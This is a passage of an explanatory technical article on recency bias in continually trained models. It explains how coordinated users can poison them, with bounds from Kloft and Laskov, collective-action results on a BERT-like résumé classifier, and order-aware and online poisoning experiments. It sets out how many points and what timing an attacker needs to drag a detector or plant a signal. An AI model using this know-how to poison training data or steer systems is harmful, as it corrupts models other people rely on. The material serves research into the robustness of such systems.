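# Recency bias in online learning: how coordinated users can override a model's training

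## How a model that keeps learning weighs new data against old

Recency bias in online learning is the tendency of a machine learning model that keeps training after release to depend more on recent data than on earlier data. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the model fits a collection of examples. When training continues after release, users supply some of the examples. If the procedure also favours recent examples, a small group of users who act together for a short time can influence the model far more than their share of all users would suggest. The familiar example is Tay, the Twitter chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post abuse, although people still dispute how much of its behaviour came from training.

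### Training once and training continually

Textbooks usually start with batch learning, in which engineers train a model on a fixed dataset and then release it. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a cat door. Engineers train its detector on pictures of cats and dogs, install it in a customer's home, and never update it except in extreme circumstances.

In online learning, the training procedure updates the model repeatedly as new data arrive. In its purest form, it handles one data point at a time. The model receives an input and makes a prediction, then the procedure uses the right answer to adjust the parameters before the next input arrives. *Online Learning* (2018), a survey of such methods, attributes much of their appeal to efficiency, since batch methods often have to retrain a model from scratch to take in new data.

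Many systems fall between these two. *Selectivity correction with online machine learning* (2020) notes that teams running batch models retrain them periodically in practice. A team that retrains every night on the past month's data has a model that lags its users by a day. Cursor, a company that makes a programming assistant, updates its coding model faster. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects users' reactions to the model, adjusts the model's parameters, tests the result and releases it, as often as every five hours.

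Even when data arrives continuously, a model does not have to learn at the fast end of this range. Read and Žliobaitė (2022) complain in *Learning from Data Streams* that researchers often assume a model must learn from one data point at a time and must not store old data, without asking whether the application needs either restriction.

### Concept drift

Models usually keep training because the world changes. Concept drift is a real change over time in the pattern that the model has to learn. Read and Žliobaitė express it as a change in P_t(X, Y), the probability distribution that produces pairs of input X and right answer Y at time t. Drift has occurred when P_{t−1}(X, Y) ≠ P_t(X, Y) for some t. They add that the change must be unforeseeable, so they count hot summers and cool winters as part of the pattern. *Expected Similarity Estimation for Large-Scale Batch and Streaming Anomaly Detection*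 (Schneider, Ertel and Ramos, 2016) instead gives seasonal temperature as an example of drift.

Fraud detection is a standard example of a task where the data change over time. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how fraudsters' changing tactics get past models that rely on static data, and how a shifting patient population in hospitals raises the risk of misdiagnosis. Specialists distinguish real drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, from virtual drift, in which only the mix of inputs changes. Real drift makes old examples misleading, as when a type of payment that used to be innocent starts to signal fraud. Virtual drift, such as a rise in the number of people who shop by phone, only makes them less relevant.

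A designer has good reason to discount old data. Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) proposed in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error* that the faster the drift, the faster a model should forget. They tested three classifiers of increasing complexity on simulated streams of 5,000 steps, in which they could set the speed of drift. The simplest classifier was most accurate under fast drift when it learned from only the latest 20 examples, the shortest memory they tried, and under medium drift when it learned from the latest 50. But under fast drift the two more complex classifiers did better with slower forgetting. Any stretch of data short enough to be current was too short for them to learn the changing relationships, so they gained more from estimating the unchanging ones well.

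Even when nobody is attacking, a model that discards more of the past learns from fewer examples, so noise affects it more. It is also unclear how much drift real systems face. Read and Žliobaitė observe that the literature contains very little evidence about which kinds of drift occur in practice, and that the word "drift" ordinarily suggests slow change. If they are right, some systems forget faster than they need to.

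### Three ways to weight a running average

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a running average, and some deployed security tools are little more than that. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a type of intrusion detector that stores only the average of the traffic so far and a threshold, and flags anything farther from the average than the threshold allows. Operators have to keep updating the detector because normal traffic varies with the time of day and the applications running.

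Recency weighting is any rule that makes recent data count for more than older data in the current model. The growing average does not use recency weighting. The two main forms of it are the sliding window and exponential forgetting.

| Rule | New average when x arrives | Weight of a point k steps old | Newest points needed to hold half the weight, after 1,000,000 earlier points |
|---|---|---|---|
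| Growing average over all n points so far | m + (x − m)/n | 1/n, whatever its age | 1,000,000 |
| Sliding window of n = 100 points | m + (x − oldest point)/n | 1/n if k < n, otherwise 0 | 50 |
| Exponential forgetting with η = 0.01 | m + η(x − m) | η(1−η)^k | 69 |

Under the growing average, n rises with every new data point, so each point moves the result a little less than the one before. Schneider and colleagues prove that their anomaly detector, updated this way one point at a time, ends up identical to the one that batch training would produce, which shows that online learning does not have to involve recency bias. They offer the other two rules because this one cannot follow drift.

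The sliding window keeps n fixed and drops the oldest point whenever a new one comes in. It has to store everything inside the window, and its predictions can jump when an influential old point falls out. Exponential forgetting avoids both problems because it stores nothing except the average. The constant η (eta), a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly each new point pulls. Writing the rule out over several steps gives

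m = ηx₀ + η(1−η)x₁ + η(1−η)²x₂ + …

where x₀ is the newest point, x₁ the one before it, and so on. Every later arrival shrinks a point's weight by the same factor, 1−η. The newest j points together hold 1 − (1−η)^j of the total, and everything older, including the value from which the average started, shares the remaining (1−η)^j.

The effective window is roughly the number of recent points that determine the current model. For exponential forgetting it is about 1/η, so η = 0.01 gives a window of 100 points, and the newest 100 points hold 63% of the weight. Kloft and Laskov reach the same rule by starting with a detector that has a fixed capacity of n points. If the detector removes a copy of the current average, instead of the oldest point, each time a new point arrives, it forgets exponentially with η = 1/n.

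If a group of users sends 69 points in a row to a model with η = 0.01, the group's share of the total weight is 1 − 0.99^69, or just over half. This share is the same whether the model received a thousand earlier points or a billion. If honest users have been sending the value 0 and the group sends 1, the average moves to about 0.5. Under a growing average over 1,000,000 earlier points, the same 69 points would hold 0.007% of the weight, and the group would need to send 1,000,000 points to reach half.

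For small η, the number of points required is about 0.69/η, so η = 0.0001 requires roughly 6,900 points instead of 69. Many systems also take one step per batch of data, which lengthens the effective window to about B/η points for batches of size B. If a company pools a very large number of interactions into each update, 69 of them will move its model much less.

Timing matters as much as η. A group that supplies one point in every hundred, evenly spaced, holds about 1% of the weight on average under all three rules. It gains an advantage by sending its points close together, which is harder on a busy service because everyone else is sending data during the same minutes.

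### Recency weighting that nobody chose

A designer who picks a sliding window knows that old data will drop out. Exponential forgetting can also happen without the designer realizing it, because it is built into the most common training method.

Gradient descent works by measuring the model's error on an example, finding which way each parameter would have to move to reduce that error, and taking a small step in that direction. Take a model with a single parameter w, which predicts the value w for everything, and let the error on a data point x be ½(w − x)². The slope of that error is w − x. With a constant step size η, one step changes w to

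w − η(w − x) = (1−η)w + ηx,

which is exponential forgetting exactly. (Without the ½, the factor is 2η.) To get the growing average instead, an engineer would have to shrink the step size to 1/n as data accumulate, and then the model would gradually stop adapting.

With many parameters, the same thing happens selectively. Suppose a linear model multiplies an input vector z by a vector of parameters w, and let y be the right answer. One gradient step on the squared error changes w to (I − ηzzᵀ)w + ηyz, where I is the identity matrix. The old parameters fade only in the direction of z, so a group whose inputs all concern one subject mainly overwrites what the model had learned about similar inputs. It also matters less whether the group's points come consecutively, because traffic on unrelated subjects does little to overwrite their effect and only other people writing about the same subject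 do so substantially.

Large neural networks have a version of this too. Most developers of language models train them with AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that also pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step (weight decay). *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) showed that the parameters AdamW produces are an exponential moving average of its recent updates, with a timescale of 1/(ηλ) steps, where η is the learning rate (the step size) and λ is the strength of the weight decay. The usual λ for language models is 0.1, according to *Straight to Zero* (2025). With that λ and a learning rate of 0.0006, the starting value in Wang and Aitchison's small language-model runs, the timescale is about 16,700 steps.

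This result concerns updates, which differ somewhat from the data behind them because each update also depends on the parameters' values at the time. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2025) measured the effect on data directly by testing finished language models on their own training text, in its original order. The models did about as well on the early text as on text they had never seen. They remembered later text best, though not always the last text, because developers normally lower the learning rate as training ends, so the final batches barely change the parameters. In one series of runs, the rate fell to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the models best retained the text from before the drop.

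The last data in a training run do not automatically dominate, and their influence depends a good deal on the learning-rate schedule. A rate near zero happens to protect earlier training, but a service that keeps learning from its users has to raise the rate again, which removes that protection.

Training a neural network on new data can severely damage its earlier knowledge and skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many purposes, so a change that helps with new examples can hurt performance on old ones. Researchers have known about the problem since 1989 and have since found it in image classifiers, game-playing systems and language models. Its size varies a lot. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) cites Luo and colleagues, who found a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after successive rounds of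 further training, and Haque, who found that some models got sharply worse while others barely changed. A drop in performance may also overstate the loss. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) cites Kotha and colleagues, who recovered lost abilities by changing the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues, who reversed some forgetting with brief training on a few old examples. No formula as simple as η(1−η)^k describes catastrophic forgetting, and the 69-point calculation applies to large networks only as an analogy.

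### Parameters, stored memory and conversation

People often say a chatbot "learned" something from its users when its parameters never changed. *AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey of memory in AI systems, separates what a language model holds in its parameters (usually called "weights") from what it reads in an external store and what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at once.

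Strictly speaking, a model is learning online only when its parameters change. Such a change affects everyone who later uses that version of the model, and one person's contribution to it is hard to find or remove.

An external store may be a search index, a database of documents or a file of notes about a user. The system retrieves relevant entries and adds them to the model's input without changing its parameters. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most deployed agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools, rely on such stores because facts inside parameters are hard to audit, hard to delete and expensive to update. A group can plant false entries in a shared store, and these may reach many users. But an entry's influence depends on whether the search retrieves it, not on an averaging rule, and an operator who finds it can delete it. Old data can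 also outweigh new data in a store. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) describes stores in which stale documents come to dominate the results as tasks grow longer.

Messages in a conversation have the narrowest effect. A user who spends an hour persuading a chatbot to adopt an opinion changes only the text in that context window. The next user starts fresh, unless the system saves the exchange to a shared memory or the company later trains on it. If the company trains on it, the weighting rules apply.

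Test-time training, which Perry (2020) examines in *Lethean Attack*, adjusts some of a model's parameters on each input as it arrives, without needing the right answer. This is online learning if the system keeps the adjusted parameters for the next input. If the system discards them, one user's input cannot affect how the model handles another's.

### Data poisoning and coordinated groups

Data poisoning means changing a model's behaviour by supplying misleading training data. Kloft and Laskov describe the attacker's position in terms of file permissions. The attacker has "append" access and can add new data, but has no "write" access and cannot alter data already collected. Anyone who uses a model that trains on its users' input has append access.

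A coordinated group is a set of users who send data towards a shared goal, or one person who does so through many accounts. The weighting rules give 69 data points the same share of weight whether they come from 69 people, one person with 69 accounts, or a single account, unless the operator limits how much each person or account can contribute. A coordinated group can also be honest. If fans agree to praise a film on the same evening, their praise has the same effect on a recommender that forgets quickly whether or not they mean it.

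Coordinated groups are also a problem for systems that try to detect drift. Schneider and colleagues call a fixed window or a fixed η "blind" adaptation, and contrast it with "informed" adaptation, in which a separate detector looks for changes in the data and gives new points more weight when it finds one. A sudden burst of data from a coordinated group is such a change, so it could set off the detector and increase the group's own weight. Read and Žliobaitė call drift detection inherently difficult and often subjective even without an adversary, because nobody can observe the true distribution, only samples from it, and here the group chooses some of those samples.

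## What the mathematics says about how far and how fast a group can move a model

The share-of-weight calculation applies to a model that learns from whatever its users send. Many systems reject inputs that look too strange, so a group has to move the model in small steps. For the simple intrusion detector that Kloft and Laskov analysed, the number of steps can be calculated exactly. The detector stores an average, c, and learns only from points within a threshold distance, or radius, r of c.

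### Dragging an average

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a piece of malicious traffic, A, that lies outside the radius. Sending A directly fails, so the attacker instead sends harmless points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest A. Each one pulls c towards A, and the boundary moves with c, so the next point can lie a little farther out.

Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the detector's rule and its current state, since anyone who can watch the traffic can compute roughly the same average. They prove that the best point to send lies on the boundary, in the direction of A. They measure progress by D, the distance in radii that the centre has moved towards A.

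Take the growing average first. The detector starts with n points, and the attacker sends every point after that. The k-th attack point enters an average over n + k points and lies one radius from the centre, so it moves the centre by 1/(n+k) of a radius. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n+k−1 and n+k. Rearranging it shows that a shift of D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) points, a number that grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph proved this in 2006, and Kloft and Laskov, who give a new proof, call the result surprisingly optimistic.

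Under exponential forgetting with η = 1/n, the divisor stays at n, so every attack point moves the centre by exactly 1/n of a radius. After i points, D = i/n. For n = 1,000, the two rules compare as follows.

| Shift of the centre | Attack points needed, growing average | Attack points needed, exponential forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 radii | 105 | 100 |
| 1 radius | 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
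| 6 radii | 402,000 | 6,000 |

A sliding window that drops its oldest point is a somewhat weaker defence than exponential forgetting, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. Once the centre has started to move, the point that drops out usually lies behind it, so each replacement shifts the centre by more than 1/n of a radius. The same calculation for this window gives about 1,700 points for a shift of three radii, instead of 3,000.

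Changing which point the detector discards does not help much either. If it discards a random point, the expected shift is again i/n. Kloft and Laskov also tried discarding the old point nearest to the new one, which keeps the stored data more varied. In simulations with 100 starting points and between 2 and 100 dimensions, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points. The attack was about as slow in few dimensions as against a growing average, but faster than i/n in many dimensions.

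The first row of the table shows almost no difference between the rules for small shifts. A growing average becomes harder to move as its history gets longer. After a million points, shifting it by 0.1 radii takes 105,000 attack points, while the same shift with a window of 1,000 still takes only 100.

### When honest users keep sending data

So far the attacker has supplied every new point. Usually honest users are sending data too, and their points pull the centre back.

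Let each new point come from the attackers with probability ν (nu), and otherwise from an honest user whose points average out to the original centre. An attack point raises D by 1/n. An honest point lies, on average, D radii behind the current centre, so it lowers D by D/n. The expected change with each arriving point is therefore

ν/n − (1−ν)D/n.

The attackers' push stays constant while the pull in the other direction grows with D. The two balance at D = ν/(1−ν), and the expected shift never exceeds that value, however long the attack lasts. Starting from D = 0 and adding up the changes gives

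E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1−ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1−ν),

where i now counts all arriving points, including the honest ones.

If attackers supply 5% of the data, the ceiling is 0.053 radii. With n = 1,000, the centre gets halfway to it after about 730 arrivals, of which the attackers send about 36. With n = 100,000, that takes about 73,000 arrivals. Under a steady attack, a larger window slows the centre but doesn't change the ceiling, which depends on the attackers' share of the data. To hold the centre three radii from where it started, a group would have to supply 75% of the data.

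Kloft and Laskov describe this ceiling as a much stronger guarantee than the exponential bound for the growing average. But they are comparing an attacker who has a small share with one who sends everything. The growing average has the same ceiling if the attacker's share is the same. Letting n rise with each arrival in the calculation above gives an expected shift of approximately

[1 − (n/(n+i))^(1−ν)] · ν/(1−ν).

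Starting from 1,000 points with ν = 5%, the growing average gets halfway to the ceiling after about 1,070 arrivals. It takes about 126,000 arrivals to get 99% of the way, compared with about 4,800 for exponential forgetting.

The ceiling applies to the expected shift. In any single run the centre fluctuates around that value, more so when n is small. The derivation also assumes that honest points always count, even after the centre has moved so far that the detector would reject some of them. Rejected points no longer pull the centre back, so a group that has moved the centre far enough can then move it faster. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops the updates when false alarms rise.

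### A test on real web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested how large a shift an attacker needs in practice, using 2,950 ordinary requests to a web server at the research institute Fraunhofer FIRST. They generated 69 attacks of 20 types with Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use. Their detector started from 250 ordinary requests, with a radius that rejected 0.1% of them, and each new point replaced the nearest old one. For one attack of each type, they sent poisoned requests until the detector accepted the attack as normal.

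Kloft and Laskov had to overwrite between 0 and 35% of the working set, or at most about 88 requests. The centre moved about half as fast as i/n. They attribute the difference to the approximations they needed to turn ideal attack points into valid web requests.

This test was easy for the attackers because they supplied all the new data and had little distance to cover. When Kloft and Laskov trained a detector on 1,000 requests, the 20 types of attack lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside its boundary. Over such distances, ln(1 + i/n) and i/n are nearly equal, so a growing average that started from the same 1,000 requests would have resisted hardly any better.

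Rearranging the ceiling formula shows that attackers who control only part of the traffic need at least a D/(1+D) share of it to achieve a shift of D. For the 20 attack types, this critical share ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov tested the 15.2% prediction by simulating that attack against a detector with exponential forgetting. The attack succeeded when the attackers supplied 16% of the traffic and failed when they supplied 14%. These results closely match the prediction, but they cover only one attack on one institute's traffic.

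Kloft and Laskov suggest that producing such a share would be very expensive on a busy site. The expense depends on how long the group has to keep it up.

### Why bursts matter

Suppose a service receives 10,000 interactions a day for a year, and a group adds 5,000 of its own on the last day. The table shows the group's share of the data for three choices of how much history counts. The last column applies the formulas above to a detector with that much history, using exponential forgetting for the two shorter periods and assuming the group's points arrive evenly mixed with the honest ones.

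| Data that count | Group's share of the data | Expected shift of the centre |
|---|---|---|
| The whole year | 0.14% | 0.0014 radii |
| The latest seven days | 6.7% | 0.067 radii |
| The latest day | 33% | 0.32 radii |

A shift of 0.32 radii would be more than enough for every type of attack in the web-traffic test. To hold a third of the weight in the year-long average, the group would have to send 1,825,000 interactions instead of 5,000.

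The burst raises the group's share of arrivals to a third for one day. The ceiling for that share is 0.5 radii, which the burst does not exceed.

The effect also ends sooner when the window is short. The group's data makes up 33% of a one-day window for one day, or 6.7% of a seven-day window for seven days. Multiplying share by duration gives 0.33 and 0.47, so the short window concentrates the group's influence without increasing the total. This helps a group that needs the model to fail at a particular moment, such as when it slips an attack past a detector. To make a lasting change, a group has to keep sending data, unless the altered model also changes what honest users do.

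### What a small share can teach a classifier

A detector with a single centre pools all its data, but a classifier, which assigns a label to each input, can treat different inputs differently. A group can therefore concentrate on inputs that few other people send. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out how much such a group can achieve. They were thinking of gig workers and consumers with legitimate interests rather than attackers.

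A fraction α of the population forms a collective. Each member adds an agreed signal to their data, such as an invisible watermark in a video or an odd character in a résumé, and gives the data an agreed label. The company trains its classifier on the mixture of the collective's data and everyone else's. The collective's success rate S(α) is the probability that the classifier assigns the agreed label to an ordinary input once someone adds the signal to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, state the result for a classifier that makes the best possible predictions from the mixed data:

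S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1−α)/α) · ξ.

Here (1−α)/α is the number of ordinary people for each member, and ξ (xi) is the fraction of ordinary data that already carries the signal.

The proof uses the fact that the classifier outputs the agreed label for a marked input unless the ordinary examples of that input outweigh the collective's. Let B be the set of marked inputs where they do. The collective's weight on B is at most the ordinary weight on B, which is at most (1−α)ξ. Dividing by α shows that the failure rate, which is the fraction of the collective's examples that fall in B, is at most (1−α)ξ/α.

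A group can be very small if it picks a rare signal. If one ordinary example in 10,000 carries the signal, a group of 0.1% of the population succeeds at least 90% of the time, and a group of 1% succeeds 99% of the time. If one in 100 carries it, the group needs about 9% of the population to guarantee a 90% success rate.

The full theorem has two more terms. The first is the suboptimality gap, Δ, which multiplies ξ. It is the largest amount by which ordinary data favour some other label over the agreed one on marked inputs, and it is zero if they already favour the agreed label. The second, ε, allows for classifiers that fall short of the best possible predictions. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of the analysis in an August 2024 revision, and later papers write this term in different ways that agree when ε = 0.

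Kloft and Laskov's upper bound limits what a group can expect to achieve. The collective action bound guarantees only a minimum, so a group too small to benefit from that guarantee may still succeed.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model similar to BERT to tag each résumé with IT skills, and repeated the training more than 2,000 times under different conditions. When members of the collective could change both text and label, fewer than 100 altered résumés gave a success rate close to 100%. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred, because only résumés that already had the target label could help teach the model the association. The researchers also gave part of the ordinary data random labels, which weakened the patterns that competed with the signal. The collective then needed fewer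 members, as the theory predicts.

This bound has no term for time, but α is the group's share of the training data, so if a company retrains its classifier only on recent data, α is the group's share of that recent data. If the group in the burst example uses a signal found in 0.1% of ordinary data, the bound guarantees it a success rate of 27% when the company trains on the whole year, 98.6% with a seven-day window and 99.8% with a one-day window.

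### Mistakes and rival groups

The original bound assumes that every member follows the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, added a term for people who send something else, either because they misunderstood or because they belong to another group. With ε = 0, the new term subtracts

(α₂/α₁) · (overlap) · (gap)

from the guaranteed success rate. The first factor is the number of such people for each member who acts correctly. The overlap is the fraction of their data that carries the correct signal, and the gap measures how strongly their data favour a different label for it.

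One experiment used 20,000 training résumés to test how members' mistakes affect a collective's success. Members were supposed to insert a curly bracket every 20 words and label the résumé "software developer". In the harshest condition, some members used the wrong character and a random label. When enough members did this, the success rate of a collective making up 0.5% of the population fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. Mistakes in the character alone did less harm.

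In the same experiment, a collective of 0.25% in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than one of 0.5% in which 40% did. The larger collective still had more members who acted correctly, about 60 against 45, so the mistakes must have done harm beyond reducing that number. On an online service, this favours one person with many automated accounts over a loose crowd of the same size, because software repeats a signal exactly.

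Rival groups can reduce a group's success more than careless members can. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) found that two groups which each succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to nearly 25% when both acted on the same classifier. Groups can clash by using the same signal for different labels, but some groups with different signals and different labels also interfered with each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to any number of groups, and it does not count groups that want the same label as competition. If two equally large groups put the same signal on all their data and want different labels, the competition term reaches 1 and the bound guarantees neither group any success.

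These bounds assume the company has unlimited data. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with bounds for finite datasets, which a group can compute with only partial knowledge of its rivals. The new bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic data and on US Census data, but they are very conservative for small groups. If a group supplies 100 of 20,000 training examples, the allowance for sampling error is far larger than the group's share, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even in the simplest case, with one marked input, two labels and 95% confidence, the group would need to supply about a tenth of the 20,000 examples to get a useful guarantee. The résumé experiments show that much smaller groups can succeed.

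### Following change and resisting manipulation

A longer window would slow a group down, but the designer chose a short one so that the model could follow drift. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) splits the error of a model trained on the latest r points into a noise term, which shrinks as 1/√r, and a drift term, which grows with r.

Suppose the quantity the model has to learn moves by 0.0001 per step, and the constant in the noise term is 1. With a window of r points, the error is then 1/√r + 0.0001r, which is smallest, at about 0.09, when r is about 290. Now let a group put 50 false points into the window, each wrong by 1. This adds 50/r to the error, and the best window grows to about 800 points. During the attack, the error is about 0.26 with the 290-point window and 0.18 with the 800-point window. When nobody is attacking, however, the longer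 window raises the error from about 0.09 to about 0.12.

The 2023 algorithm chooses r from the data without knowing the speed of drift in advance, and comes close to the best balance between the two original terms. It measures error against the distribution currently producing the data, so if a group has changed that distribution, the algorithm can achieve low error while still following the group.

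Researchers have studied the same conflict in bandit problems, where a program repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and receives a reward each time. For example, a news site might choose which headline to show and count clicks as the reward. Regret is the reward the program loses by not always choosing the best arm. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) shows that methods using exponential forgetting or a sliding window both come close to the lowest possible regret when rewards change abruptly.

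It also shows that if a method's regret over T rounds grows only as log T in a stable world, its regret in a world with abrupt changes cannot be of a smaller order than T/log T. For a million rounds, log T is about 14 and T/log T is about 72,000. To keep its regret that low in a stable world, the method must almost stop trying arms that have done badly, so it is slow to detect when one of them improves.

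Forgetting old observations does not entirely remove the problem. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for one standard sliding-window method, no window length achieves the slowest possible growth of regret with T, even if the environment changes at most once. Short windows repeatedly discard useful observations, while long ones retain misleading observations from before the change.

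*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) models manipulation by giving each arm a fixed true average and letting an adversary alter the observed rewards by a total of C. The paper gives a method whose regret grows in proportion to C, apart from logarithmic factors, and proves that no method with logarithmic regret when rewards are uncorrupted can avoid this dependence. Such methods rarely try the weaker arm, so an adversary needs to falsify only a few observations to mislead them.

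*Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026) distinguishes the two models. A corruption budget adds up alterations to rewards whose true averages stay fixed, while a drift budget of the kind the paper uses counts lasting changes in the averages themselves. A method built for one model can do badly under the other. Suppose an arm's true average changes by 0.5 halfway through a million rounds. A drift budget counts one change, but a corruption budget adds 0.5 for each of the remaining 500,000 rounds. The corruption budget C is then 250,000, and a guarantee proportional to C is nearly useless.

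The opposite mismatch also weakens the regret guarantee. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that treating corruption as ordinary drift gives a regret bound of √T + C^(1/3)T^(2/3). With T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 1,000, the second term is 100,000. A term proportional to C would be 1,000, before constants and logarithms.

An operator may not be able to tell from the data which case applies. *Adversarially robust change point detection* (2021) studies adversaries who contaminate a fraction of the data to create false changes or hide real ones, and finds that the size of change a method can detect depends on that fraction. For example, suppose a service tracks the proportion of users who like something, and a group supplies a fraction ν of the ratings. If the group votes "like" before a real rise in the proportion and "dislike" after it, it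 can completely hide a rise of up to ν/(1−ν). At ν = 5% that is 5.3 percentage points, and collecting more ratings would not help if the group's share stayed the same.

Waiting helps to tell a genuine change from a false one, because a genuine change usually lasts, while a group has to keep working to maintain a false one. But if the change is real, the model is out of date during the wait.

### Which assumptions fail for neural networks

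In the detector, every honest point pulls the centre back. In a neural network, honest data on other subjects may do little to reverse what a group has taught it, for the reason given earlier for linear models. In that case, the relevant share is closer to the group's share of data on its chosen subject. If a group supplies 5% of all data, all of it on a subject that makes up 0.5% of honest traffic, it supplies about 91% of the data on that subject. The ceiling formula gives about 10 radii for a 91% share, compared with 0.053 for a 5% share. A neural network has no such radius, so these figures only illustrate how much the overall share can understate the risk.

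A network also does not limit each example's effect to 1/n of a radius. The effect depends on the network's current parameters, the learning rate and the other examples in the batch. For networks trained by gradient descent, Hardt and colleagues show that a collective can steer the company's model to any target, as long as the path from the original model avoids places where the gradients from ordinary data are too large for the collective to counteract. But the collective needs more control than in the résumé experiments, because it has to influence the gradients throughout training. Users of a commercial service cannot normally see those gradients or the model's parameters. Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the detector's exact state at every step, which most real groups would not.

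The ceiling formula also assumes that honest users behave the same way whatever the model does, which is not true of recommenders. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model promotes a video because it predicts that people will like it, and people then watch the video because the model promoted it. If a group gets a video promoted, honest viewers may add to the group's effect instead of reversing it.

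Their survey includes a theorem by Perdomo and colleagues about when such feedback dies out. If the training objective has a single, sufficiently sharp minimum and users respond weakly enough to the model, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from a stable model by a fixed factor below 1. After seven rounds, less than 1% of a disturbance remains if the factor is 0.5, and almost half remains if it is 0.9. Neural networks generally do not meet the condition on the training objective, so the theorem does not guarantee that they recover.

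The collective action bound has the best experimental support for networks, since its predictions matched the results from the résumé classifiers well. But those classifiers learned from a fixed dataset, and Hardt and colleagues found that collectives needed more members when the model was less thoroughly trained. A service that trains only briefly on each new batch of data may therefore be harder to influence than its window length suggests.

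## Experiments on classifiers and recommenders that learn from a stream

The bounds above depend mostly on how much data a group supplies. In practice, the order of the data and the model's state when the data arrive also matter. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) measured how much an attacker gains by exploiting the order.

### Attackers who use the order of the data

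Wang and Chaudhuri attacked a linear classifier that learned from a stream of 400 examples, taking one gradient step on each. Its task was to distinguish handwritten ones from sevens, sandals from boots, spam from ordinary email, or one synthetic cluster of points from another. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could change a limited number of examples to make the classifier less accurate.

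The order-aware attackers calculated how changing each example would affect later versions of the model. Wang and Chaudhuri compared these attackers with two others. One used a method designed for fixed datasets and put the poisoned examples at random positions, and the other only swapped labels. The best order-aware attack did more damage than either, and was highly effective on every task except the synthetic one.

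The best positions depended on the step size and on the attacker's goal. The table uses the settings for three of the four tasks; those for spam differed slightly. Its second column applies these step sizes to the one-parameter model from the first section. In that model, an example that arrives at step i ends up with weight η_i(1−η_{i+1})…(1−η_400).

| Step size at step t | Weight of the last example, compared with the first | Best positions if only the final model matters | Best positions if every model matters |
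|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 (constant) | 7.4 times | End | Start, or spread out |
| 0.1/√t (slow decay) | 2.2 times | End | Start, or spread out |
| 0.25/t (fast decay) | 0.01 times | Start | Start |

The ratios are only a guide, because the real classifier has more parameters and a different measure of error, but they match the positions the attackers chose for damaging the final model. Under fast decay, the steps become tiny before the model has learned much from later data, so the first few examples dominate. A step size of 1/t would have given every example equal weight. Wang and Chaudhuri found fast decay the most vulnerable of the three rules, so letting a model stop adapting does not by itself make it safe.

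When an attack is judged on every model in the stream, an early change has more time to do harm. One of the attacks concentrated its changes at the start on the spam and synthetic tasks, but spread them out more on the two image tasks. The short stream probably contributes to the early concentration. With a constant step size of 0.005, the effective window is 200 examples, half of the stream, so early damage remains for much of the test. In a service that runs for years, that damage would fade long before the end.

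The attacker's share of the stream was also not especially small. When Wang and Chaudhuri recorded which stretch of the stream was best to attack, they let the attacker change 40 of the 400 examples in the image tasks, 80 in the spam task and 160 in the synthetic one.

### Planning without knowing the future

*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) drops the assumption that the attacker knows what other users will send next, since real attackers do not. The attacker sees each example as it arrives, knows the model's current parameters and update rule, and can alter the example before the model learns from it. Each step carries a penalty that combines the size of the alteration with the model's distance from the attacker's target.

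They treated this as a control problem. At each step, the attacker uses the data seen so far to simulate what might arrive next, plans a series of alterations, makes only the first, and then plans again.

One test used a clustering model on data with two groups of points, centred on −1 and +1. The model's centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker tried to push them outwards to −3 and +3. The total costs over 500 steps, with later costs discounted, were as follows.

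| Attacker | Total cost |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,643 |
| Minimises the cost of the current step only | 3,372 |
| Plans ahead using past data | 1,265 |
| Knows all future data | 1,256 |

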